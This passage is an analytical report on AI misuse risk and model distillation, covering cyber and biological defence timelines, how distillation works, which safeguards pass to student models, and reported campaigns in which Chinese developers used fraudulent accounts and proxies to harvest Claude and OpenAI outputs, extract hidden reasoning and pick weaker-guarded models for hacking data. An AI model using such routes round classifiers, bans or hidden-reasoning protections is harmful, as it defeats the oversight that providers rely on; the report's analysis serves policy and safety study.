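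OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in without the normal safeguards, and no user was misusing them. The break-in therefore doesn't show how well those safeguards stop criminals, or whether publishing the weights would have led to more attacks. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders. If it had done so earlier, the investigators might have been able to get help from a closed model.

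### Why defence is slower in biology

In the defence against Covid-19, designing a vaccine took much less time than getting it authorised. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. By speeding up the design, a perfect AI model could have saved only a few days out of eleven months.

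Most of the remaining time went on trials and manufacturing. Researchers had to vaccinate volunteers and wait to see who fell ill. Companies needed factories, ingredients and trained staff to make hundreds of millions of doses, and health services then had to give them to people. Detecting an outbreak also takes physical work, such as collecting samples and processing them in a laboratory. A model can suggest a vaccine or help interpret the results, but people still have to build the factories and wait just as long for trial participants' immune systems to respond.

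Amodei worries that biological attacks could be quick while defence is slow. It is well established that defence is slow, even though the first Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year. The claim that attacks will be quick is a prediction about future models.

An attacker also has to obtain the materials, grow the organism, keep it alive, produce enough of it and spread it. The model can only give advice on this physical work. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that these obstacles will probably stop many amateurs for now.

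Even so, an attacker would need to succeed only once, perhaps in a single laboratory, and a contagious disease would then spread without further effort, while defenders would have to protect whole populations. Wide access to a model with dangerous biological abilities would also give defenders little they couldn't get another way, because vaccine developers are few enough for a company to vet.

### Why one rule may not suit every ability

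| | Cyber attack | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| How a model could help attackers | Finding flaws and writing attacks | Planning and troubleshooting |
| What attackers must still do | Get the attack to a vulnerable computer | Laboratory work and spreading the agent |
| How a model could help defenders | Finding flaws and writing repairs | Designing vaccines and tests |
| What still slows defenders | Checking, releasing and installing repairs | Trials, manufacturing and distribution |
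| Time needed for protection | Days to months for one flaw | Many months to years |

A rule that let developers publish any model's weights after six months could work fairly well against cyber attacks if defenders used that time to repair their software. Many of the flaws the model could find would then be fixed before attackers got the weights. The same delay would help much less against biological attacks, because six months is too short to develop a vaccine and nobody would know which disease to prepare for.

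For biology, it makes more sense to keep the dangerous ability out of published weights for as long as the danger lasts. This may also be more practical, because filtering training data has worked better for specialised biology than for hacking. DeepSeek's policy already allows for such differences because it rates each risk area separately.

### Vetted access and who is left out

Vetted access is a possible compromise, but in cybersecurity a great many people need it. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 200, it chose new ones where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools,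 which means the project included at most about one in a thousand of them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since widened their programmes, but small hospitals, volunteer maintainers and independent researchers may still struggle to qualify. Defenders outside the United States also depend on the American government for access. Its export order in June led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 worldwide.

People without access to a model still benefit when others use it to fix software they rely on. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that could have let an attacker run a convincing fake website for a bank. The library's developers fixed it, and device owners who install the update are protected without using the model. But outsiders are unlikely to check the programs an organisation wrote for itself or how it set up its network.

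Vetting also takes time that an organisation under attack doesn't have. AI companies could give advance approval to firms that investigate break-ins, so that a victim could call one immediately. That would have helped Hugging Face with the refusals, but it would still have had to send its logs and passwords to an outside company. An organisation that can't accept this needs a model it can run itself, and an older open-weight one may be enough.

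Maintainers can get some of the benefit without having the model. In October, Anthropic launched a service that scans an open-source project at the maintainer's request and returns the findings. It can reach many more projects than vetted access can, but maintainers, many of whom are already short of time, have to work out which findings are real.

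## How distillation works and which abilities and safeguards it passes on

A company can keep a model's weights private while millions of people use it, and a rival can train its own model (the "student") on the answers of the original (the "teacher"). Premise 5 of the case for closed models is that this training doesn't transfer the dangerous abilities. How much transfers depends partly on how much of the teacher the student's developer can see, and a rival sees much less than the teacher's owner.

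### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. In the classic form of distillation, the student model learns to match the teacher model's probabilities.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They worked with models that label images and speech, and noticed that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers contain useful information. An image model may give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the probability it gives to a carrot. The full list of probabilities shows the student which things look alike, so it learns more from each example than it would from the label "BMW" alone.

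For a language model, training repeats four steps:

1. Both models receive the same text.
2. Each gives a probability to every possible next token.
3. A formula measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
4. The training program changes the student's weights slightly to reduce that number.

The standard formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and Σ means adding up the results for all the tokens. The divergence is zero if the two lists are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the text so far is "The patient has a" and only three words can follow.

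| Next word | Teacher (p) | Student (q) | p ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fever | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 |
| cough | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 |
| rash | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0851 |

The divergence is about 0.085 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the divergence falls to about 0.023 nats.

Hinton and colleagues used the cross-entropy, −Σ p ln q, which exceeds the divergence by an amount that depends only on the teacher. Reducing one therefore reduces the other by the same amount.

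They also softened the teacher's probabilities, because a confident teacher gives wrong answers probabilities so close to zero that they hardly affect training. They divided the teacher's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

In a test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when it learned from the correct labels alone. When it also learned from a larger network's softened probabilities, it made 74, close to the larger network's 67.

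### Learning from text alone

Someone who sees only the text a closed model writes, and not the probabilities behind it, has to collect sampled answers and fine-tune the student to reproduce them. In the example above, they would see "fever" about seven times in ten, and after ten samples there would still be a 35 per cent chance that "rash" had never appeared. With enough samples, the student's probabilities still move towards the teacher's, but this takes more data than training on the probabilities directly.

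The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a small case from a Reuters review of Chinese documents. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer said the method was attractive because one expensive query could be useful many times.

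A developer that has the teacher's weights can also use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher gives its own probabilities at each point. The student therefore gets corrections on the mistakes it tends to make. Moonshot apparently used this method with its own models. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party research notes on Hugging Face, the company first trained nine specialist models and then used several teachers to train one student. The use of distillation therefore doesn't show that a developer copied a rival.

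Reasoning traces are more useful to a student model than answers alone because they show how to reach the answer. The answer to a competition maths problem may be a single number, but on one set of such problems DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem, all of which a student can learn from. These included attempts to check its work and correct mistakes.

Hiding the teacher model's reasoning trace removes this material, but a rival can ask the teacher to explain a finished answer step by step, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude. The explanation is probably a weaker substitute because it may leave out the false starts and checks in the original reasoning.

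A teacher can also act as a grader. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher marks them, and training makes the better answers more likely. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, which trains a model by trial and reward, compares each mark with the others in its group:

advantage = (mark − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers get marks of 8, 6, 6 and 4, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. Training then makes the student more likely to produce the best answer, which has an advantage of about +1.4, and less likely to produce the worst, which has an advantage of about −1.4. The teacher doesn't need to write an answer for the student to copy.

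Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader in this way. But a student can also learn to exploit a grader's mistakes, so DeepSeek avoided model graders when training R1 on maths and programming. It used fixed rules instead, such as whether the final answer was correct.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek distilled R1, its large reasoning model, into six existing open models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights by fine-tuning them on 800,000 samples collected with R1. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), about 600,000 of the samples contained reasoning, and the rest covered tasks such as writing. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the six models afterwards.

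DeepSeek also trained the base model of one student, Qwen2.5-32B, with reinforcement learning instead of distillation, for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives the percentage each model got right on competition maths (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

| Model | Maths | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
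| Llama student, 70 billion weights | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Same Qwen base, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

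Distillation beat reinforcement learning on the same base model by 26 points in maths, 7 in science and 17 in programming. DeepSeek concluded that a small model might never match distillation through this kind of reinforcement learning, even with enormous computing power. DeepSeek tried only its own method, so a better one might narrow the gap.

No student matched its teacher. The smallest one scored three times as high as GPT-4o in maths but well below it in science and programming. The 70-billion-weight Llama student did slightly worse in maths than a Qwen student less than half its size, so a student's abilities evidently also depend on what it learned before distillation.

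DeepSeek ran these tests itself and had full access to R1, including its traces. A rival using a closed service with hidden traces and blocked topics would probably get less from the same number of samples. Distillation can help a developer catch up, but this experiment gives no evidence that it can put one ahead. DeepSeek wrote that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

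### Which safeguards pass on

Distillation cannot pass on classifiers, monitoring or account bans, because they are not in the teacher's outputs. In DeepSeek's jailbreak tests, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9 per cent of the time on its own and 4.3 per cent of the time with the company's risk-control system. A student trained on R1's answers has no such system unless its developer builds one.

A student model can learn refusals because they are text, but only if its developer keeps them in the training data. A developer that wants the model to program better has a reason to delete them, since refusals contain no programming.

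Researchers have deliberately passed refusals on to student models. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly every request, including harmless ones, yet its students learned safer behaviour without refusing harmless requests. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that two of R1's students, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, shared some refusal patterns. The Llama student's decision to refuse depended heavily on the first sentence of its reasoning, whereas the decision developed more gradually in OpenAI's gpt-oss. The paper suggests distillation may be one reason for this difference, because students may copy the form of careful reasoning without all of its function.

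Training a student model on a teacher's refusals can make the student less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used about 28,000 refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. The students became less safe, although only 3.1 per cent of the jailbreaks in the test worked on o1-mini itself. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that larger or more capable teachers did not always produce safer students.

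A student may also stop refusing requests it used to refuse. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. Other behaviour can improve or worsen. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled models gave stereotyped answers to ordinary prompts 10.5 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for ordinary models. But in one privacy test, the distilled models leaked information 49.7 per cent of the time, compared with 96.5 per cent for the ordinary models.

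Anthropic writes that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, since it loses business to such models, but it is right about classifiers and bans. For refusals, the claim is too strong as a general rule, because the student's developer can keep the teacher's refusals or add its own. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did until someone altered it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, says more cautiously that safeguards do not necessarily transfer.

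Adding refusals after distillation can weaken a student's reasoning. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), one of R1's students became 25.3 per cent safer after training on another model's safety data, but its reasoning got noticeably worse. A developer in a hurry may not accept weaker reasoning in exchange for safety. It may not even notice that the student has lost the teacher's safeguards. According to *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), evaluations usually check whether students kept the teacher's abilities, not its safety.

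### Whether blocked abilities stay behind

A student learns from the outputs its developer can collect. If a classifier blocks the teacher's answers about building cyber attacks, the training data will contain few of them, and the student should learn less about that subject. This would support premise 5, because a provider could protect its model's most dangerous abilities without preventing all distillation.

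But a student model can learn an ability without seeing examples of it. Hinton and colleagues removed every image of a 3 before distilling their digit network. The student still recognised 87 per cent of the 3s in the test, and 98.6 per cent after the researchers corrected one setting that made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned from the teacher's probabilities which other digits looked a little like a 3. A rival that sees only a closed language model's text doesn't get those probabilities, so the result is weak evidence about copying such a model.

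Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training a student model on harmless-looking answers from a well-guarded model can still increase the student's harmful abilities. Blocking dangerous answers may therefore reduce what a student learns, but it doesn't ensure that harmful abilities won't transfer.

### The distillation explanation for Kimi K3

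Kimi K3 may be a real example of distillation failing to pass on a blocked ability. In July 2026 it came close to the best closed models on many general tests but was far behind them at building exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may be the reason. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, and Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about cyberattacks. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers about programming and general knowledge, K3 could have learned those subjects well but exploit-building badly.

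This is a reasonable hypothesis, but nobody outside Moonshot knows what was in K3's training data, and several other explanations fit the results.

K3 also did badly in maths. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that it solved about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level maths problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90 per cent. The article treats both gaps as possible signs of distillation. But blocked answers cannot explain the maths gap, because the cyber classifiers don't cover maths. K3 may be worse at very hard problems of every kind, perhaps because distillation copies easier skills better or because Moonshot had less computing power.

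K3 also seems to have considerable knowledge of exploits. According to Irregular, it solved several short tasks that involved attacking browsers and corrupting a program's memory. Open models in general have trouble with long operations, so K3's trouble with them doesn't need an explanation specific to cyberattacks.

Another possibility is that K3's general scores overstate its ability. If Moonshot tuned it for well-known tests, as Clark suspects, the cyber results may be closer to its true level, and the gap to explain between its cyber and general abilities is smaller.

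Distillation may also have contributed too little to leave such a mark. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects argues that it helped K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi writes that distillation from Claude, probably from Fable in particular, is clearly part of the explanation for K3 but nowhere near all of it. Moonshot had little time to distill Fable, which went on sale only the month before K3 came out, but it could have used older Claude models for longer.

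The amount is hard to establish even in principle, because some distillation may be accidental. DeepSeek says the web pages it used to train its V3 model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek has a reason to say this, since American officials have accused it of copying OpenAI deliberately. But anyone who trains on recent web pages will probably pick up some text written by these models.

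K3's successor provides the strongest reason for doubt. In Moonshot's own tests, K3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench as K3 had in the British and American tests, even though Moonshot had removed cybersecurity data from its training. If the two scores are comparable, Moonshot made this gain in a few months while closed models were still blocking such requests. Lacking the blocked answers might still have held K3 back, but it can't have been an obstacle for long.

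The British and American testers had switched off the safeguards around the closed models, which The Decoder sees as support for its explanation. This shows that the closed models have abilities their customers can't easily reach. But that would be equally true if Moonshot had never used Claude, so it doesn't favour distillation over the other explanations.

Researchers could test the general claim safely with a controlled experiment on a harmless subject, such as chess. They could train two copies of a student model on the same teacher's answers, but leave out everything about chess for one copy. The difference in their chess scores would show how much blocking the subject reduced what the student learned. Outsiders would need to see Moonshot's training data to test the claim for K3 itself.

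### Hidden traits

A student model can sometimes acquire a trait that isn't visible in its training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those sequences acquired the same preference, although the animal was never mentioned in them. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the original finding applies when the teacher and student share a base model.

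Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. If the student and teacher start with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also tends to move its other behaviour towards the teacher's. This link is absent when the models start with different weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that hidden preferences can also pass between different models, though usually much more weakly. They trained many students on numbers from biased teachers and control students on numbers from unbiased ones, then counted the students that named their teacher's favourite animal more readily than every control did.

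| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

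The rise is the median increase in the probability of naming the animal, in percentage points. Most of these models had only 160 million weights, so larger ones may behave differently. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried the experiment with larger models from the Qwen and OLMo families and found no transfer in either direction. Tang and colleagues searched many training settings for any that worked, which may be why they found weak effects where the other researchers found none.

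In some of the small models, the frequency of particular numbers was enough to pass on much of the preference. Someone reading the sequences would be unlikely to notice this pattern, and deleting every mention of the animal would not remove it.

A rival that distils Claude into a model of another family is therefore unlikely to transfer many of Claude's traits through unrelated text such as number sequences. Ordinary writing may transfer more. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between families through natural-language text that the researchers had filtered. The risk is probably greatest when a developer trains a model on text from an altered copy of the same model, because any flaw in the copy's behaviour could pass to the new model unnoticed.

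Most of this research concerns simple preferences. It shows that filtering a teacher model's outputs may not remove every trace of its characteristics, but it is not evidence that a student model can learn how to build a cyber attack from a teacher's lists of numbers.

### Distillation from open models

An open-weight teacher has none of the barriers that make a closed model hard to copy. The student's developer can run the teacher privately and see its full traces and probabilities, and no provider can count the requests, notice a pattern or close the account. If the developer rents a hosted copy instead, the host might notice the distillation, but the company that made the teacher would not.

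An open teacher also needn't have any blocked subjects, since people can run it without classifiers and remove its refusals. A student of GLM-5.3 therefore needn't have any gaps that blocked answers leave in a student of Claude. But the student would learn from a weaker teacher, because the best open models are some months behind the closed ones.

Distillation may affect misuse mainly by reducing the hardware an attacker needs. Kimi K3 needs data-centre machines, but a much smaller student model can run at home. *Muted Distillation* (2026) used a Qwen teacher with 397 billion weights to train students with 9 billion and 27 billion. At four bits per weight, a common level of compression, the smaller student needs about 4.5 gigabytes of memory and the larger one about 13.5. Many personal computers can hold the smaller student, and a powerful home computer can hold the larger one.

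Someone has to run the large teacher to collect its answers, but only once. Other people can then download the student, as they could with all six of DeepSeek's. They can also alter it without much hardware. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) notes that a single graphics processor is enough to fine-tune an R1 student with 8 billion weights.

Small students can beat a leading closed model at some tasks. DeepSeek's 14-billion-weight student came out three months after an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading closed model of late 2024. In DeepSeek's tests, the student scored 69.7 per cent in competition maths, compared with 16.0 for Claude, and 53.1 per cent in programming, compared with 38.9. Claude was ahead in science, by 65.0 to 59.1. The student had one advantage in this comparison, because it wrote out long reasoning and that version of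 Claude did not.

These tests don't measure hacking or weapons work. A small student would probably do worst on long network attacks, where every step has to succeed, and on subjects that require a lot of specialised knowledge. It might do much better on a short, narrow task such as writing one kind of malicious program. Safety testers usually examine the large model that a company releases, so a dangerous small student could appear later untested.

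## The reported distillation campaigns and the response to them

American AI companies say that Chinese developers have distilled their closed models on a huge scale without permission. These accusations are the main real-world evidence on premise 5, that a closed model's dangerous abilities do not leave through its outputs. Most of the evidence is in the American companies' private records, and these companies compete with the developers they accuse, so it matters how they identified those developers and what they counted.

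### The first accusations

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek may have used its data to train a rival model, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. OpenAI has also told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to access American models, Just Security reports.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of running distillation campaigns against Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and the model's response, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

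Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so buyers there go through proxy services, which resell access using large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

Anthropic says it identified all three companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata, and the computers that sent the requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their services. Anthropic traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release.

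Ordinary customers also switch to new models, so switching alone would prove little. Anthropic's stronger argument that this was distillation is how repetitive the requests were. Hundreds of accounts might send tens of thousands of versions of the same prompt, all aimed at one narrow skill. Few ordinary customers would have a reason to do this.

### From three companies to seven

In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic next accused operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of holding 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* that Alibaba had no comment.

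By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies. It gave totals for five of them, which come to about 190 million exchanges.

| Company | Earlier count | September count | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million (announced in February) | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
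| DeepSeek | 150,000 (announced in February) | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million (announced in February) | None | | |
| SenseTime | None | None | | |

The two Alibaba figures overlap in May and early June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The totals may also understate DeepSeek's use relative to Alibaba's, because Anthropic counted only two weeks of DeepSeek's exchanges. DeepSeek's total was about a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily average was more than half of Alibaba's.

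Proxy networks make the totals less certain. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic could therefore be right that a company used Claude but attribute too many or too few exchanges to that company.

Two of the accusations involve customers who didn't know they were using Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests from Kimi users to Claude over ten days, showed the users Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the conversations for training. It says DeepSeek did much the same with selected users of programming tools. One Kimi user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, submitted surveillance data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. If Anthropic is right, this user got help from a closed model that Anthropic doesn't offer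 in China.

A developer can also obtain Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' services. Anthropic also says MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company. The service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect conversations for training.

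### What a count of exchanges leaves out

A large number of exchanges does not necessarily mean a large gain in ability. An exchange might be a long programming session or a single grade for a student model's answer. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Z.ai over ten days in June, but Z.ai used most of them to clean up text it had already collected. Some of the Moonshot exchanges answered customers' questions and may never have become training data.

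A small number of exchanges can also be valuable. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to train the smaller models it distilled from R1, so even the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to it could have been useful. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, about a thousand times as many, did not necessarily improve its models a thousand times as much, because later examples often repeat what a model has already learned.

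Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It also says that in its own research, fewer exchanges than these companies collected produced large gains in programming and reasoning. This makes it plausible that the campaigns worked, but measuring how much Qwen gained would require comparing it with a version trained without Claude's answers, which only Alibaba could easily do.

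Alibaba also had Claude help build its training systems and research new model designs. This help could improve Qwen without distillation, and a count of exchanges doesn't separate the two uses of Claude.

### A campaign aimed at hacking ability

Most of the campaigns targeted programming, reasoning and tool use, but Z.ai's was more directly relevant to misuse. According to Anthropic, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, its researchers turned public data about software flaws into hacking challenges and collected solutions from another American company's best model. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers.

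Z.ai had first tried to use Claude Fable, but gave up because Fable's cybersecurity safeguards made the answers less useful. Anthropic says Z.ai's employees then chose Opus 4.6 and the other company's model because they judged the safeguards weaker. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claims in October.

The case suggests that strong safeguards can stop others from copying a dangerous ability through a model's outputs, as premise 5 requires, but that they protect only the model that has them. GLM-5.3 later scored highest among open-weight models on Epoch's cyber index. Nobody outside Z.ai knows how much of the model's ability came from the challenges, from other distillation or from Z.ai's own work.

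Anthropic gains from this account, which presents its safeguards as better than a competitor's. But Anthropic also admits that Z.ai got useful work from one of Anthropic's own models, which makes the account somewhat more credible.

### Whether Moonshot copied Claude Fable

Michael Kratsios of the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to make Kimi K3, but this accusation has less support. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects doubts that Moonshot had enough time. Fable had been on sale for only a few weeks when Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July.

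A few weeks of Fable's answers could still have been useful in post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines how a model performs particular tasks. The answers probably contributed little to pretraining, which takes much longer.

Anthropic's evidence also points to older models. Anthropic says the campaigns it attributed to particular companies targeted its Opus models, and Moonshot sent most of its customers' requests to Opus. Anthropic's September report describes only one attempt on Fable, by Z.ai. Moonshot could therefore have learned a lot from Claude without copying Fable.

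Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. It told China's National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to K3's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. This could be true even if Moonshot also trained K3 on Claude's answers, since better architecture and better training data can each improve a model.

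### OpenAI's account of July

On 30 September, OpenAI made its own accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, saying that a group of users had tried to extract the reasoning its models normally hide. The attempts began in early July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests, about four each, which is few enough to escape notice in any one account. OpenAI eventually found related activity among more than 15,000 users and says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

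OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. It was not sure that everyone involved was working together, so the 15,000 users may not all be linked to Moonshot. OpenAI also did not say how many attempts succeeded or which models the users targeted, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

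Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that Moonshot used this reasoning to train Kimi K3. But K3 came out eight days before the campaign peaked, so most of what the users obtained could only have helped a later model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled the company's models.

In early July, independent researchers extracted hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not repeat the attack after the three companies had acknowledged their report. The attack shows that the reasoning could be extracted, but not who took it. The Stack describes research by eight people at seven institutions, who suggested that Moonshot may have obtained such reasoning from American models. They also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Their work is useful because it does not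 depend on the accusers' private records.

### The claim about GPT-6 Astra

In October, the technology news site The Information reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train new models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an update of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. It cited unnamed people with direct knowledge. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, neither the two companies nor GPT-6 Astra's developer had publicly confirmed the claim, and nobody had published account records or training data to support it.

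The timing is tight but possible. OpenAI was still preparing to release Astra at the start of September, and Moonshot unveiled K3.1 Pro in October. In OpenAI's own tests, attacks often recovered Astra's hidden reasoning under its original safeguards, which makes the claim more plausible. A rival could therefore have taken the reasoning, but the tests don't show that Moonshot or DeepSeek did.

If the claim is true, it might help explain why K3.1 Pro was so much better than K3 at building exploits. But Astra's safeguards should have blocked many requests for exploit work, and Moonshot could have achieved the improvement in other ways. The evidence for this accusation is so far weaker than for Anthropic's, since Anthropic at least described how it traced the accounts.

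### Ordinary distillation in China

Much distillation in China is done openly, without fake accounts. For an investigation that The Straits Times published in November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that distillation had spread from university experiments to mainstream industry. Companies sell software that automates it, and specialist workers prepare the training material.

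Alibaba researchers described one such project in April 2025. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, improved and scored the answers, and then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems, then using the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

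These documents are good evidence that Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American models, because the developers wrote many of the documents themselves. They are not evidence of fraud or of campaigns involving millions of requests. The published projects used models well below the current frontier, so they probably did little to spread the most dangerous abilities.

The Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Eight government agencies backed it in a policy package in January 2026, although the documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to distil American models. When American officials complained at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments,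 according to an American official.

Both sides accept that distillation is common and often legitimate, but they disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress it explains. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason these models have caught up so much. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nobody has published a measurement that would settle this.

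The legal position is also disputed. Reuters describes distillation as legal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. A company that breaks those terms may be in breach of contract without having committed theft. Anthropic alleges the use of stolen credit cards or access keys, which would be a more serious offence regardless of what the outputs were for.

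Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic says was fair use. The legal questions differ, but the publishers' complaint resembles Anthropic's complaint about distillation, that a company built a product by training on someone else's work without permission.

### How providers try to stop it

Providers try to find out who is sending requests and to make the answers less useful for training another model. They cannot block every request that would produce good training data, because ordinary customers ask the same questions.

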